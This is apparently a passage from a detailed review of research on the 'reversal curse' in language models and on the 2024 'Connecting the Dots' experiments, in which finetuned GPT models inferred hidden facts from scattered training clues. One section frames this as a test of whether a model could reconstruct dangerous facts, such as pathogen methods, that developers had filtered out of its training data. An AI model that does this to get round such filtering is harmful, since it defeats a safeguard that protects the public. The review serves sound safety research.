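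Grosse and colleagues note that an influence function describes how a model responds to small changes around its final weights, so it could miss a slower reorganisation during training that let the model connect the two orders. They say this remains possible. Berglund and colleagues add that the results rest on a series of approximations, which they find convincing, and on private models that outsiders can't examine.

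Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used the more direct method of training models from scratch in *Physics of Language Models*, which appeared a few days after *The Reversal Curse*. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. After training a model on all the biographies, they trained it on reverse questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. A typical question was to name the person with a given birth date and birthplace.

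Accuracy was near zero even in the easiest version, in which the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It remained near zero when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions in with the biographies from the beginning, and when they gave each person five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the name.

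This setup answers two objections to the finetuning experiments. The models learned the facts in pretraining, and they practiced the reverse question itself on tens of thousands of people, whereas GPT-3 had 30 facts stated in both orders. Reversal also did not improve with more training data the way another task in the study did. The same kind of model struggled to state whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, but its accuracy rose from 60% to 95% as the number of people in the training questions rose from 2,500 to 50,000.

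Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the failure holds regardless of model size, but they tested only small models, so their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Their main model was about as large as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). In a later version of the paper, they report the same result with models 5.5 times larger, datasets 50 times larger, and the Llama and Mistral architectures.

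Allen-Zhu and Li stress that their tests of large models are only illustrative, since they could not control what GPT-4 had trained on. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time. It did better with Bible verses because it could write down the verse number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. Those steps are in the context window, so this is a way around the problem and not an example of out-of-context reasoning.

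### Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B"

Another early objection was that "A is B" does not always imply "B is A". "The sky is blue" does not imply that blue is the sky, so a model that does not reverse such a sentence might be right about English. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it does not apply to the experiments. Each invented description was supposed to fit only one person, so "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" states an identity, and identities are symmetric. The questions about celebrities used parent and child, a relation and its converse, so those statements can also be validly reversed.

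The test prompts already contained the description, and the model only had to fill in a name. Given the description, the right name should be more likely than a random one, even if writers never start with the description. This answers a subtler version of the objection, which is that a model trained on 30 sentences in one order has some evidence that people always state the fact in that order, and so might be right to give the reversed sentence a low probability.

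Psychologists have long found that people, too, have more trouble recalling things backwards than forwards. Most of us, for example, recite the alphabet more slowly in reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite this work, along with research in which primates often failed to reverse what they had learned in one temporal order. They don't know of any effect in people as stark as a score of zero, and they leave open whether the human and machine effects are related. Reciting a sequence backwards is also closer to the test with *Pride and Prejudice* than to naming the composer of a piece. A proper human comparison would have to teach people new facts in one order and question them in the other. For obscure names, people might even do better in reverse, since recognising a name is often easier than producing it.

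The paper's wording on logic changed between versions. An early version appeared at two NeurIPS 2023 workshops, one on attributing model behaviour and one on failure modes. In its abstract, Berglund and colleagues wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction" and fail to generalise a common pattern in their training data. They ended by describing GPT-4's results on celebrities as another failure of logical deduction, and hypothesised that the reversal curse had caused it.

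The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2024 has neither statement. It keeps the point about the pattern in the training data and adds that models can deduce the reverse when "A is B" is in the prompt. The experimental figures are the same in both abstracts. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because a model that reverses a statement in its prompt almost perfectly can evidently make the deduction, but it can't recall a fact from training when it starts from B. The introduction to the conference paper, however, still offers "a basic failure of logical deduction" as one perspective on the result, now locating the failure in the training process, and then calls this a simplification.

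## Explanations and changes to the training data, 2023 to 2024

Suppose a model has learned the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A question about Pfeiffer's son reverses the order of the names and also replaces "mother" with "son". Berglund and colleagues' celebrity questions made both changes at once, so they couldn't show which one caused the failure.

*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested changes in relation word and order separately, and found that the models handled the switch between "parent" and "child" but failed when the order was reversed. The paper trained four copies of Llama-1 7B on 1,513 real pairs of celebrities and parents, using a different phrasing for each copy. One copy saw only sentences of the form "B's child is A", with the parent first. When asked "B is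 whose father?" or "B is whose mother?", which keeps the order but changes the relation word, it was right 99% of the time. When asked "Who is A's father?" or "Who is A's mother?", which also reverses the order, it was right 1% of the time. Another copy was trained on "A is B's child" and asked "Who is B's child?", which keeps the relation word but reverses the order. It was right 1.4% of the time.

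Writing out the reasoning didn't help either. Guo and colleagues gave the models five worked examples, each of which recalled a training fact and then reversed it. The copy trained on "A's father is B" scored 5.8% on "Who is B's child?" with these examples and 6.2% without them. This is unsurprising, because the training sentence the model would have to recall begins with the child's name, which is the answer to the question.

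### Why learning A to B can leave B to A unchanged

The loss in next-token training has no term for predicting an earlier name from a later one, and *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) hypothesizes that this contributes to the reversal curse. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved this for some very small models by following how each training step changes the weights.

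Their main case is a transformer, the architecture of the GPT and Llama models, with only one layer. Each training sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Under their assumptions, the prediction of the last token depends only on a table of scores $Y$, which has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If the sentence starts with token $i$, the probability that it ends with token $j$ is

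$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{Y_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Y_{ik}}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues call $Y_{ij}$ the weight from $i$ to $j$. One training step on a sentence that starts with $i$ and ends with $j$ changes row $i$ by

$$\Delta Y_{ik} = \eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[k=j] - P(k \mid i)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[k=j]$ is 1 for the correct last token and 0 for every other. The score of the correct token rises and the other scores in row $i$ fall. No other row changes. The reverse question starts from $j$, so its answer depends on row $j$.

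In a simple example, the vocabulary has four tokens: "Hawthorne", "composed", "Melodies" and "by". All scores start at zero, so every token has a probability of 25%. The model trains repeatedly on "Hawthorne composed Melodies", with $\eta = 1$. At the first step, the score from "Hawthorne" to "Melodies" rises by $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the other three scores in that row fall by 0.25. The probability of "Melodies" is then $e^{0.75} / (e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25})$, or about 48%.

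| Training steps | Score, Hawthorne to Melodies | Score, Melodies to Hawthorne | Probability of "Melodies" after "Hawthorne composed" | Probability of "Hawthorne" after "Melodies by" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 48% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0 | 65% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0 | 92% | 25% |

The reverse probability stays at 25% however long training continues, because no training sentence starts with "Melodies". Adding a different fact in both orders, such as "Barrington directed Journey" and "Journey by Barrington", would change the rows for "Barrington" and "Journey" but leave the row for "Melodies" at zero. Zhu and colleagues proved the same result for a vocabulary of $M$ tokens. The forward probability approaches 1, but the reverse probability doesn't rise above $1/M$, even when the training data contain other pairs in both orders.

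Real models represent tokens as vectors and share weights across tokens, rather than storing a separate row for each token, so training on one sentence could affect another. Zhu and colleagues examined this in a simpler model, where the score of $y$ after $x$ is $x^\top \Theta y$ for a matrix of weights $\Theta$. A training step on the pair $(x, y)$ adds roughly $\eta\, x y^\top$ to $\Theta$, which raises the forward score by about $\eta (x \cdot x)(y \cdot y)$ and the reverse score by about $\eta (x \cdot y)^2$. For random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions, $x \cdot y$ is typically around 0.1 in size, so the reverse score gains about a hundredth as much as the forward score, and even less in higher dimensions.

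Zhu and colleagues mention two ways to avoid the asymmetry. One is to constrain the weights so that both scores always rise together, but nobody knows how to do this for the many relations in a language. The other is to use a symmetric loss, which would be simpler, but a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

To test whether depth makes a difference, they trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch. The training data contained 140 entity pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but it predicted the missing orders no better than chance. Its internal scores showed the same asymmetry as in the theory, with values near zero for the missing orders.

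These results explain why next-token training naturally leads to this failure, but they don't show that a large pretrained model has to fail. In the one-layer model, the relation token has no effect on the prediction and nothing is shared between facts, so the model cannot store a rule that "composed" and "by" are inverses. The 24-layer model could in principle store such a rule, but it was trained on only 140 examples made up of meaningless tokens. A model with a broad knowledge of English starts with much more information that it could use to learn the rule, so the finetuning experiments are better evidence about such models than the theorem is.

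### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem more generally. A model of text represents a joint probability, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens. For two tokens, it can be written in two ways:

$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

The two products must be equal for a true probability distribution, but they can differ in a neural network. Next-token training adjusts only the terms on the left. A sequence of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such factorizations, one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted, and ordinary training uses one of them. Kitouni and colleagues say a model has the factorization curse if it gives different probabilities to the same sequence under different orders. Under this definition, the reversal curse is one instance of a broader failure that depends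 on which tokens the model had to predict and which it could see while predicting them.

This account also clarifies in what sense the model has the information. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a name $n$ given a description $d$ is

$$p(n \mid d) = \frac{p(n)\,p(d \mid n)}{\sum_{n'} p(n')\,p(d \mid n')}.$$

Every term on the right is a forward probability, so someone with a list of all the names could work out the answer by running the model once per name. A model that must produce the name from the description in one go would need to do an equivalent search internally, and next-token training on name-first sentences doesn't reward that.

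Kitouni and colleagues tested the idea by varying the training objective. In one task, models learned invented keys paired with values, each made of several tokens, and then had to retrieve keys from values. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy forward and 0% backward. Masked training, in which the model restores hidden tokens using the text on both sides, removed the gap when it hid a fixed share of the tokens, but accuracy was poor in both directions, at 21% and 22%. One reason is that a name can be longer than the stretch of text that the training hides, so the model can always see part of it. When the hidden share varied at random from nothing to everything, accuracy was 100% both ways. (This version is a form of masked diffusion, which later work on the reversal curse took up.)

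The advantage was smaller on more realistic material. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, the variable-rate model named the person from a birth date 68% of the time, against 0% for ordinary training. On questions about Wikipedia passages, with models of 100 million parameters, it scored 7.9% on backward questions, against 4.3% for ordinary training, but only 11% on forward questions, against 14%. Kitouni and colleagues also finetuned Mistral 7B, an open model pretrained in the ordinary way, on the passages. It reached 21% on forward questions and about 5% on backward ones, which was about where its backward accuracy started. Their abstract concludes that scale cannot solve the problem, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, since Mistral 7B was the largest model they tested.

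### When the answer is already in the question

If the difficulty is searching for a name, a short list of candidates should help. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, leaving out the facts given in both orders. They then asked open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The open-question scores below measure how many words of the correct answer appeared in the reply.

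| Model | Order in training | Open: name to description | Open: description to name | Choice: name to description | Choice: description to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | Name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | Description first | 5.7 | 91.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
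| Llama-3 8B | Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Description first | 5.8 | 94.2 | 24.2 | 22.3 |

The models show the reversal curse on the open questions in both halves of the table. For facts learned name first, they chose the right name for a description about three-quarters of the time, even though they could almost never write that name unaided. Lin and colleagues argue that the models do link the name and the description to the same person, and that the problem is recalling facts backwards.

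The results for description-first facts are much odder, because Llama-2 13B produced the right name 91% of the time without options but did little better than chance when the name was one of the options. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. The recalled fact usually started with a name, whether the question asked for a name or a description. In one case, a model that had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

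Lin and colleagues call this habit a thinking bias, and it explains both halves of the table. With four names in the prompt, a model can start from each name and check whether the description it recalls fits the question. That turns one reverse query into four forward ones, which works only if the model learned the facts name first. When Lin and colleagues asked unmodified chat models about real celebrities, the recalled facts started with names more than 90% of the time, so the habit doesn't come from the finetuning. They are less sure where it does come from, but suggest it may reflect how people usually arrange information in sentences.

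Lin and colleagues argue that the models weren't simply picking the name that had appeared most often alongside the description, because that would have worked equally well for description-first facts, where the models failed. The result doesn't contradict the near-zero scores that Lampinen and colleagues found on a forced choice between names, because the prompts in that test didn't list the names, so the model had no name to start from.

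The bias was hard to remove. When Lin and colleagues extended training on description-first facts from 3 passes to 20, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed near chance. Adding answered multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only for those people. The pattern also persisted in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, although Lin and colleagues reused the training settings of the smaller models.

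The test format also matters when comparing GPT-3 with BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions and was trained to restore hidden words. Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, report that BERT is immune to the reversal curse. It scored around 99% in the reverse direction on Berglund and colleagues' data, where GPT-3 had scored close to zero. But they had turned the test into a classification task, so BERT only had to assign a label, whereas GPT-3 had to write the name. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

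Their other experiments also give reason for doubt. When BERT had to judge statements about the unions and intersections of three sets, it tended to accept those that repeated the same names and reject those with new ones, regardless of the logic. If it judged reversed facts in a similar way, it only needed to recognise that a name and a description belonged together. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which models like BERT showed the curse. Fixed-rate masking, the method used to train BERT, also did badly in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments when the model had to produce the answer. Reading in both directions may remove the asymmetry, but it is not enough to make a model good at recall.

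### Training on reversed text

Berglund and colleagues augmented their training data but never reversed the facts they were testing. Thirty wordings of "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" train a model only to predict the title from the name. In 2024, two groups reversed the text of the facts they planned to test, and accuracy rose sharply.

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each document twice, once as written and once reversed. The results depended heavily on the unit of reversal. Reversing "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" word by word gives "Melodies Abyssal composed Hawthorne Uriah", and a model trained on that string learns to produce the name backwards. Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps their words in order, which gives "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne". Another method, which needs less computation, cuts the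 text into segments of random length, reverses the order of the segments and puts a marker between them.

In a test with invented code words, word-by-word reversal produced 96% accuracy on reverse queries for two-word names, 17% for three-word names and 2% for five-word names. Entity-preserving reversal reached 100% at every length. Random-segment reversal also worked if the segments could be at least as long as the names.

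Golovneva and colleagues then finetuned Llama-2 7B on invented celebrities, with the following accuracy on reverse queries.

| Finetuning text | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Original order only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and entity-preserving reversal | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Entity-preserving reversal does little for descriptions because it keeps names intact but scrambles everything else. Forward accuracy barely changed under either method.

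Guo and colleagues used a second language model to split each sentence into meaningful phrases. During training, a sentence appeared in its original order, with its phrases reversed, or with its phrases shuffled, each a third of the time. For Llama-1 7B, accuracy in naming invented celebrities from their descriptions rose from 0% to 100%. The method of *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, which changes the model's attention and training objective instead of the data, had reached 68%. On Berglund and colleagues' reversed instructions, accuracy rose from 3% to 87%, but it fell from 100% to 90% in the original direction. When sentences were split into fixed chunks of five words instead of meaningful phrases, the model named people just as well but reached only 52% on the reversed instructions.

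Both groups worked with small sets of facts, whereas models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more pretraining data alone won't remove the problem, since a large share of facts appear only rarely, and often in one order. They pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a model trained on two trillion ordinary tokens, which took the same amount of computation. They then gave the models the names of celebrities' parents and asked for the celebrity children, counting a question as correct if any of ten tries was right. The ordinary model scored 3.9%, and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. A model trained with random segments reversed scored 6.6%, and it averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, close to the ordinary model's 49.4%. The scores on the parent questions are too low to show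 that a large model trained this way would reliably recall facts in reverse.

Reversed text can also teach falsehoods. A model that took "Abyssal Melodies composed Uriah Hawthorne" for ordinary English would learn the relation backwards, since Hawthorne composed the symphony. Golovneva and colleagues expect a model to recognise reversed text from its strange syntax, which is plausible for a long document but less so for a short sentence. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations between three entities. When they reversed the entities without marking the text, the model gave the wrong entity 44% of the time. With a marker around the reversed text, it made no such errors. A valid reversal needs the inverse relation as well as the opposite order, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out. Later researchers had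 language models write such reversals in normal English.

### A cure or a supplied answer

A model that answers correctly after this training was trained on each tested fact in the same order as the question. In that sense, the person who prepared the data made the inference, and the model only had to recall the result.

Golovneva and colleagues' biography experiment supports this reading. After entity-preserving reversal, their model could give a person's full name from all six attributes 99% of the time, but the last name alone 0.3% of the time. After word-by-word reversal, it could give the full name 0% of the time and the last name 99% of the time. No method helped when the question contained only a birth date, because the name in the reversed text came after all the attributes together. A model that had learned to reverse facts in general should not depend so closely on how the text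 was split for reversal.

These results still involve some generalisation. The model trains on scrambled sentences but answers questions in ordinary English, so it must transfer the association from one form of text to the other rather than just repeat a stored sentence. Golovneva and colleagues compare the reversed text to a second language, and models often transfer facts between languages.

A model cured of the reversal curse would reverse a new fact after seeing it in one order. The evidence from this period suggests that changing the training data did not produce such a model. In Golovneva and colleagues' code-word test, the standard training data included half of the pairs in both orders, but accuracy on the other half was 0%. Guo and colleagues' method works on the facts in the finetuning data, so it gives no reason to expect a model to reverse other facts. A better test would be to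 pretrain a model on reversed text and then finetune it on new facts in their original order only, but Golovneva and colleagues' main results don't include that combination. When they finetuned their reverse-pretrained model on new facts, they again added the reversed versions. It named 78% of the people correctly from their descriptions, compared with 85% for the ordinary model pretrained with the same computation.

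## Inferring hidden facts from scattered training data: the 2024 experiments

No change to training data tried in 2023 or 2024 clearly taught a model to reverse a new fact it had seen in only one order. But in June 2024, *Connecting the Dots* reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could make an inference that looks much harder. Treutlein and colleagues finetuned the models on thousands of short documents that each gave a small clue to a hidden fact. No document stated the fact, but the finetuned models could often state it.

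The experiments were a first step towards testing Evans's worry that models could piece together facts their developers had removed from the training data. For example, a developer might delete every statement of how to make a pathogen but leave indirect evidence in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

### The setup and the five tasks

Each task has a hidden value, which Treutlein and colleagues call the latent, and a single training document usually reveals very little about it. The test questions take a different form from the training documents, none of which appear in the prompt. For example, a model finetuned only on distances and directions might be asked "What is a common food enjoyed in City 50337?"

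In the earlier experiments with invented chatbots, the training data described each chatbot's behaviour in words. In the 2024 experiments, the data contained only observations, so the model had to work out the hidden fact as well as use it.

Treutlein and colleagues finetuned models through OpenAI's service on many wordings of each question. In most tasks the training documents were short Python programs, because this format had worked better in preliminary experiments. The table gives an example of each task and a main result for GPT-3.5.

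| Task | Training document | Hidden value | GPT-3.5 after finetuning | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Names the city 56% of the time | At most 20% if it ignores the label |
| Coins | The result of one flip of coin KLS | KLS lands heads 70% of the time | Tells which side is more likely better than chance, but not whether a coin is biased | 50% by guessing the side |
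| Functions | One input and output of a function | The function is x // 3 (division by 3, rounded down) | Writes a correct definition 43% of the time | 3% |
| Mixture of Functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | The functions are x − 1 and 3x | Picks exactly the right pair about 15% of the time at best | 10% by guessing pairs |
| Parity Learning | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | Each variable is 0 or 1 | Gives 80% probability to the right value | 50% by guessing |

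Most scores are the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over several finetuned copies. For answers longer than one token, the researchers estimated this probability by sampling repeatedly.

### Locating an unnamed city

For the Locations task, Treutlein and colleagues chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a random five-digit label. Each training document contained a question about the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and another place, along with the answer. They compared each labelled city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles, and rounded the results to the nearest hundred. Each labelled city had 5,045 documents.

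A person could solve this task by drawing circles on a globe. One training document says that City 50337 is 2,300 km from Istanbul, which places it somewhere on a circle around Istanbul. Another says it is 9,000 km from Seoul. The two circles cross near Paris and in the desert of northern Sudan. A third document puts the city 10,200 km from Lima, which rules out the Sudanese location, about 12,500 km from Lima. With hundreds of distances, the random errors in them largely cancel out. The three documents never appeared together in one prompt, so the model could only combine them through the changes that each made to its weights.

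After this training, GPT-3.5 named the right city in 56% of its valid answers. It also gave 57% probability to the right food when the other four options came from nearby countries. To answer the food question, the model has to connect the label to a country and then the country to a food.

Treutlein and colleagues had to choose the wrong answers carefully, because even a model without finetuning tended to pick the country in the middle when the options were a country and its closest neighbours. They tested France with the countries around Belgium, so that France was no longer in the middle. GPT-3.5 still identified the right country, and could also pick the right city from a list of large cities in the same country.

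The finetuned models' distance estimates for new cities more than 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average. They did worse for closer cities, perhaps because they had trained almost entirely on long distances. A model could therefore identify City 50337 as Paris and still misjudge its distance from a nearby city.

The task was made easier by two design choices. Every prompt began with the explanation that a GPS company gives cities around the world unique IDs, so the model only had to work out which city each label stood for. All five cities were also famous, which mattered because GPT-3.5 would identify Ankara as Istanbul, even with distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. The 56% therefore measures the model's ability to identify a famous city and doesn't show how precisely it could locate an arbitrary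 point. It also comes from only five hidden values, since all ten finetuned copies used the same cities with different labels.

### Coins

In the Coins task, the model trained on the outcomes of flipping four invented coins. A single flip gives very little information about whether a coin is biased, whereas a distance gives fairly precise information. Two of the coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the finetuning runs and 80% of the time in the other half.

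Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. In 122 flips, a 70% coin gives about 85 heads on average and an 80% coin about 98, and each count typically varies by four or five. Using a cutoff of around 92 heads to identify the coin would be wrong about one time in ten. The models trained on 1,500 documents per coin, so they had more than enough data.

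When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all the models preferred 0.8. Those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models had evidently learned something about the size of the bias, but their preferred answers alone did not show it.

The models may have answered badly because they had learned the wrong bias. On the training task, they gave about 97% probability to the favoured side of an 80% coin and 82% to that of a 70% coin. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that earlier training on human feedback could have made the models overconfident, or that OpenAI's undisclosed finetuning method could be responsible. When they rescored the answers against the biases the models had learned, the multiple-choice scores didn't change.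 The scores for stating the probability fell for GPT-3.5 and rose for GPT-4, so the rescoring didn't settle whether the wrong bias explained the bad answers.

GPT-3.5 could often tell which side a biased coin favoured and use this to place a bet, but it failed to tell biased coins from fair ones. *Connecting the Dots* says in its abstract that models trained on individual flips can state whether a coin is biased. In these tests, only GPT-4 could do this.

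### Parity Learning

The hidden values in the Parity Learning task are eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document is a program that adds four, five or six of them and prints 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. If $b_i$ is the value of variable $i$ and $r$ is the printed result, the document states that

$$b_{i_1} + b_{i_2} + \dots + b_{i_k} \equiv r \pmod 2, \qquad k \in \{4, 5, 6\}.$$

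Sums modulo 2 of four or six variables can't determine the variables' values on their own, because swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves those sums unchanged. The swap does change sums of five, so the model needs those to find the values.

Treutlein and colleagues chose this task because computer scientists have long studied parity as a hard learning problem. This version is easier than the general problem, since eight variables have only 256 possible settings and the results contain no errors. The programs could also repeat variables, which then cancel in pairs, so a program that computes A + A + B + B + C prints the value of C. About 18% of the possible five-variable sums reduce to a single variable. If the three sum lengths were equally common, these sums would make up about 6% of the 32,000 documents. A model that learned to cancel repeats could have found each value from a single document,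 so success here is weaker evidence of combining clues than in the Coins task.

GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80%, whether the question was in English or Python. It could also use the values in new programs, for example to decide which of two words to print. For some of these tests, the researchers put worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because finetuning had biased the models toward answering 0 or 1. The examples gave no information about the eight hidden variables.

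### Functions that the model could and couldn't state

In the Functions task, GPT-3.5 trained on 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. Each training example gave the output of a function for a whole number between −99 and 98, and there were about 13 examples for every function and input. For eight of the functions, other documents showed the model how to combine them, for instance by applying one function to the output of another. *Connecting the Dots* gives these average scores:

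| Test | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition in Python | 43% | 3% |
| Choose its description from five options | 74% | 20% |
| Find an input that gives a stated output | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the output of another | 23% | 8% |

The baseline for writing definitions, measured with questions about other functions, is only 3%, so a general habit of writing common functions can't explain the 43%.

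Performance varied widely between functions. The model wrote the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time, but showed no sign that it could define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it seems to have learned that the function added a small number, but not which one. It also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2 and −5x + 3.

Some of the failures were related to the random names. When a name started with "py", the model sometimes replied with the text that Python displays for a function object, including a memory address, instead of a definition. Treutlein and colleagues say that tokenization and the other functions in the training set may also have affected the results, and warn that results for individual functions are noisy. Another set of finetuning runs might rank the functions differently.

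The failure on x + 5 is especially odd because the model did well in a separate experiment with much larger constants, including x + 883. That experiment tested whether the model could only state functions it had often seen in pretraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, since x + 883 was one of the functions with extra training on combinations and x + 5 was not. But the extra training doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the model could often define x − 1 without it and struggled with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3 despite it.

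Combining two hidden functions was much harder than stating one. The model scored only 23% when applying one function to the output of another. The text of *Connecting the Dots* gives the margin over the baseline as 6 percentage points, though the figures above imply 15. The margin was 20 points for adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions. These combination tests were also the only ones for which the training data included examples of the same kind of question, though about other functions. The researchers had found the task too hard for the model without such examples.

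### Why finding an input was possible despite the reversal curse

The training data gave each input before its output, so asking the model for the input that produces a given output reverses the training order. It still answered correctly 60% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the functions are simple rules instead of arbitrary links between names. A model that has learned that a function subtracts 1 can find the input by adding 1, which it could already do after pretraining. It has no similar way to work out a composer's name from the title of an invented symphony.

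The other reverse questions gave the model a list to choose from. In one, the model had to pick which of five labelled cities was in France, and in another, which of five function names matched a definition. As in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, a model could check each option in turn, so these successes are compatible with the reversal curse. A more direct test of the curse would be to have the model write the label for Paris without showing it any labels.

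### A hidden pair of functions with no name

In most of the tasks, a label such as "City 50337" gives the model a name to associate with the hidden value and hints at what it has to infer. Treutlein and colleagues designed Mixture of Functions to test whether a model could succeed without a label. For each finetuning run, they chose two functions from a set of five. Each document applied one of the two, without naming it, to three inputs and gave the outputs. The model could work out which function was in use from the first pair and then predict the other outputs. To predict the first output well, it had to learn that two functions were possible.

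GPT-3.5 learned to make these predictions almost perfectly, but it was bad at saying which functions they came from. The test listed all five functions and counted an answer as correct only if it selected exactly the right two. The model scored about 15% at most, while picking two functions at random would score 10%. Treutlein and colleagues report that the model scored above their own baseline, which measured how often models chose a given pair regardless of their training, but they acknowledge that the performance was poor in absolute terms.

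The finetuned model did better than one without finetuning when asked how many functions there were. The correct answer was two in every run, so the researchers couldn't check whether the model's answer would change with the number of functions. Results improved when the test began with an imitation of a training document in which the outputs were hidden. But showing more than one input tended to worsen answers to questions about the largest or smallest possible output.

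This is the weakest of the five results, and arguably the most relevant to the worry about censored data, because clues to a deleted fact would not be labeled as belonging together.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

Treutlein and colleagues finetuned GPT-4 on every task except Functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 had a higher average score than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. In Locations, it also did better on the training task, with an average error of about 180 km compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks, the two models predicted the training data about equally well, so GPT-4 scored higher there because it was better at using what it had learned to answer new kinds of questions.

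The researchers had chosen the finetuning settings on GPT-3.5 and reused them for GPT-4, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The two models did about equally well on the exact bias of a coin. GPT-4 did better on the other Coins tests, but part of that advantage could come from better general reasoning, for example about how to place a bet.

"Connecting the Dots" tested only one model family from outside OpenAI, Llama 3, and only on Parity Learning. Both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model beat the baseline. The smaller model was better at stating a variable's value directly, while the larger one was better at using the values in some of the new programs. This is the study's only comparison between two known sizes of one model family, and it shows no clear benefit from size. The Llama models also trained on 384,000 examples, twelve times as many as the GPT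 models, so their success doesn't show that they learn as efficiently.

### The same documents in the prompt

To compare finetuning with in-context learning, Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 training documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without finetuning it. They selected documents relevant to each question and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. On average, this worked worse than finetuning in all five tasks. The model essentially failed in Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. It beat the baseline in the two function tasks, and it did better than the finetuned model at applying one function to the output of another.

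Reversal showed the opposite pattern, with GPT-3 answering almost perfectly when the fact was in its prompt and failing completely after finetuning. But the comparison doesn't show that finetuning is generally the better way for a model to infer a hidden value, and Treutlein and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming this. They chose the tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and made no particular effort to improve the in-context results. Finetuning also used far more data, with up to 32,000 relevant examples. In the Coins task, prompts with 10 or 100 flips didn't contain enough information to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence.

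Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement, so the researchers doubt that a shortage of examples explains the failures. Their doubt is plausible for Locations, where a few accurate distances are enough to identify a famous city. GPT-4 did better in context in preliminary tests. For Locations, the researchers also tried GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than finetuned models.

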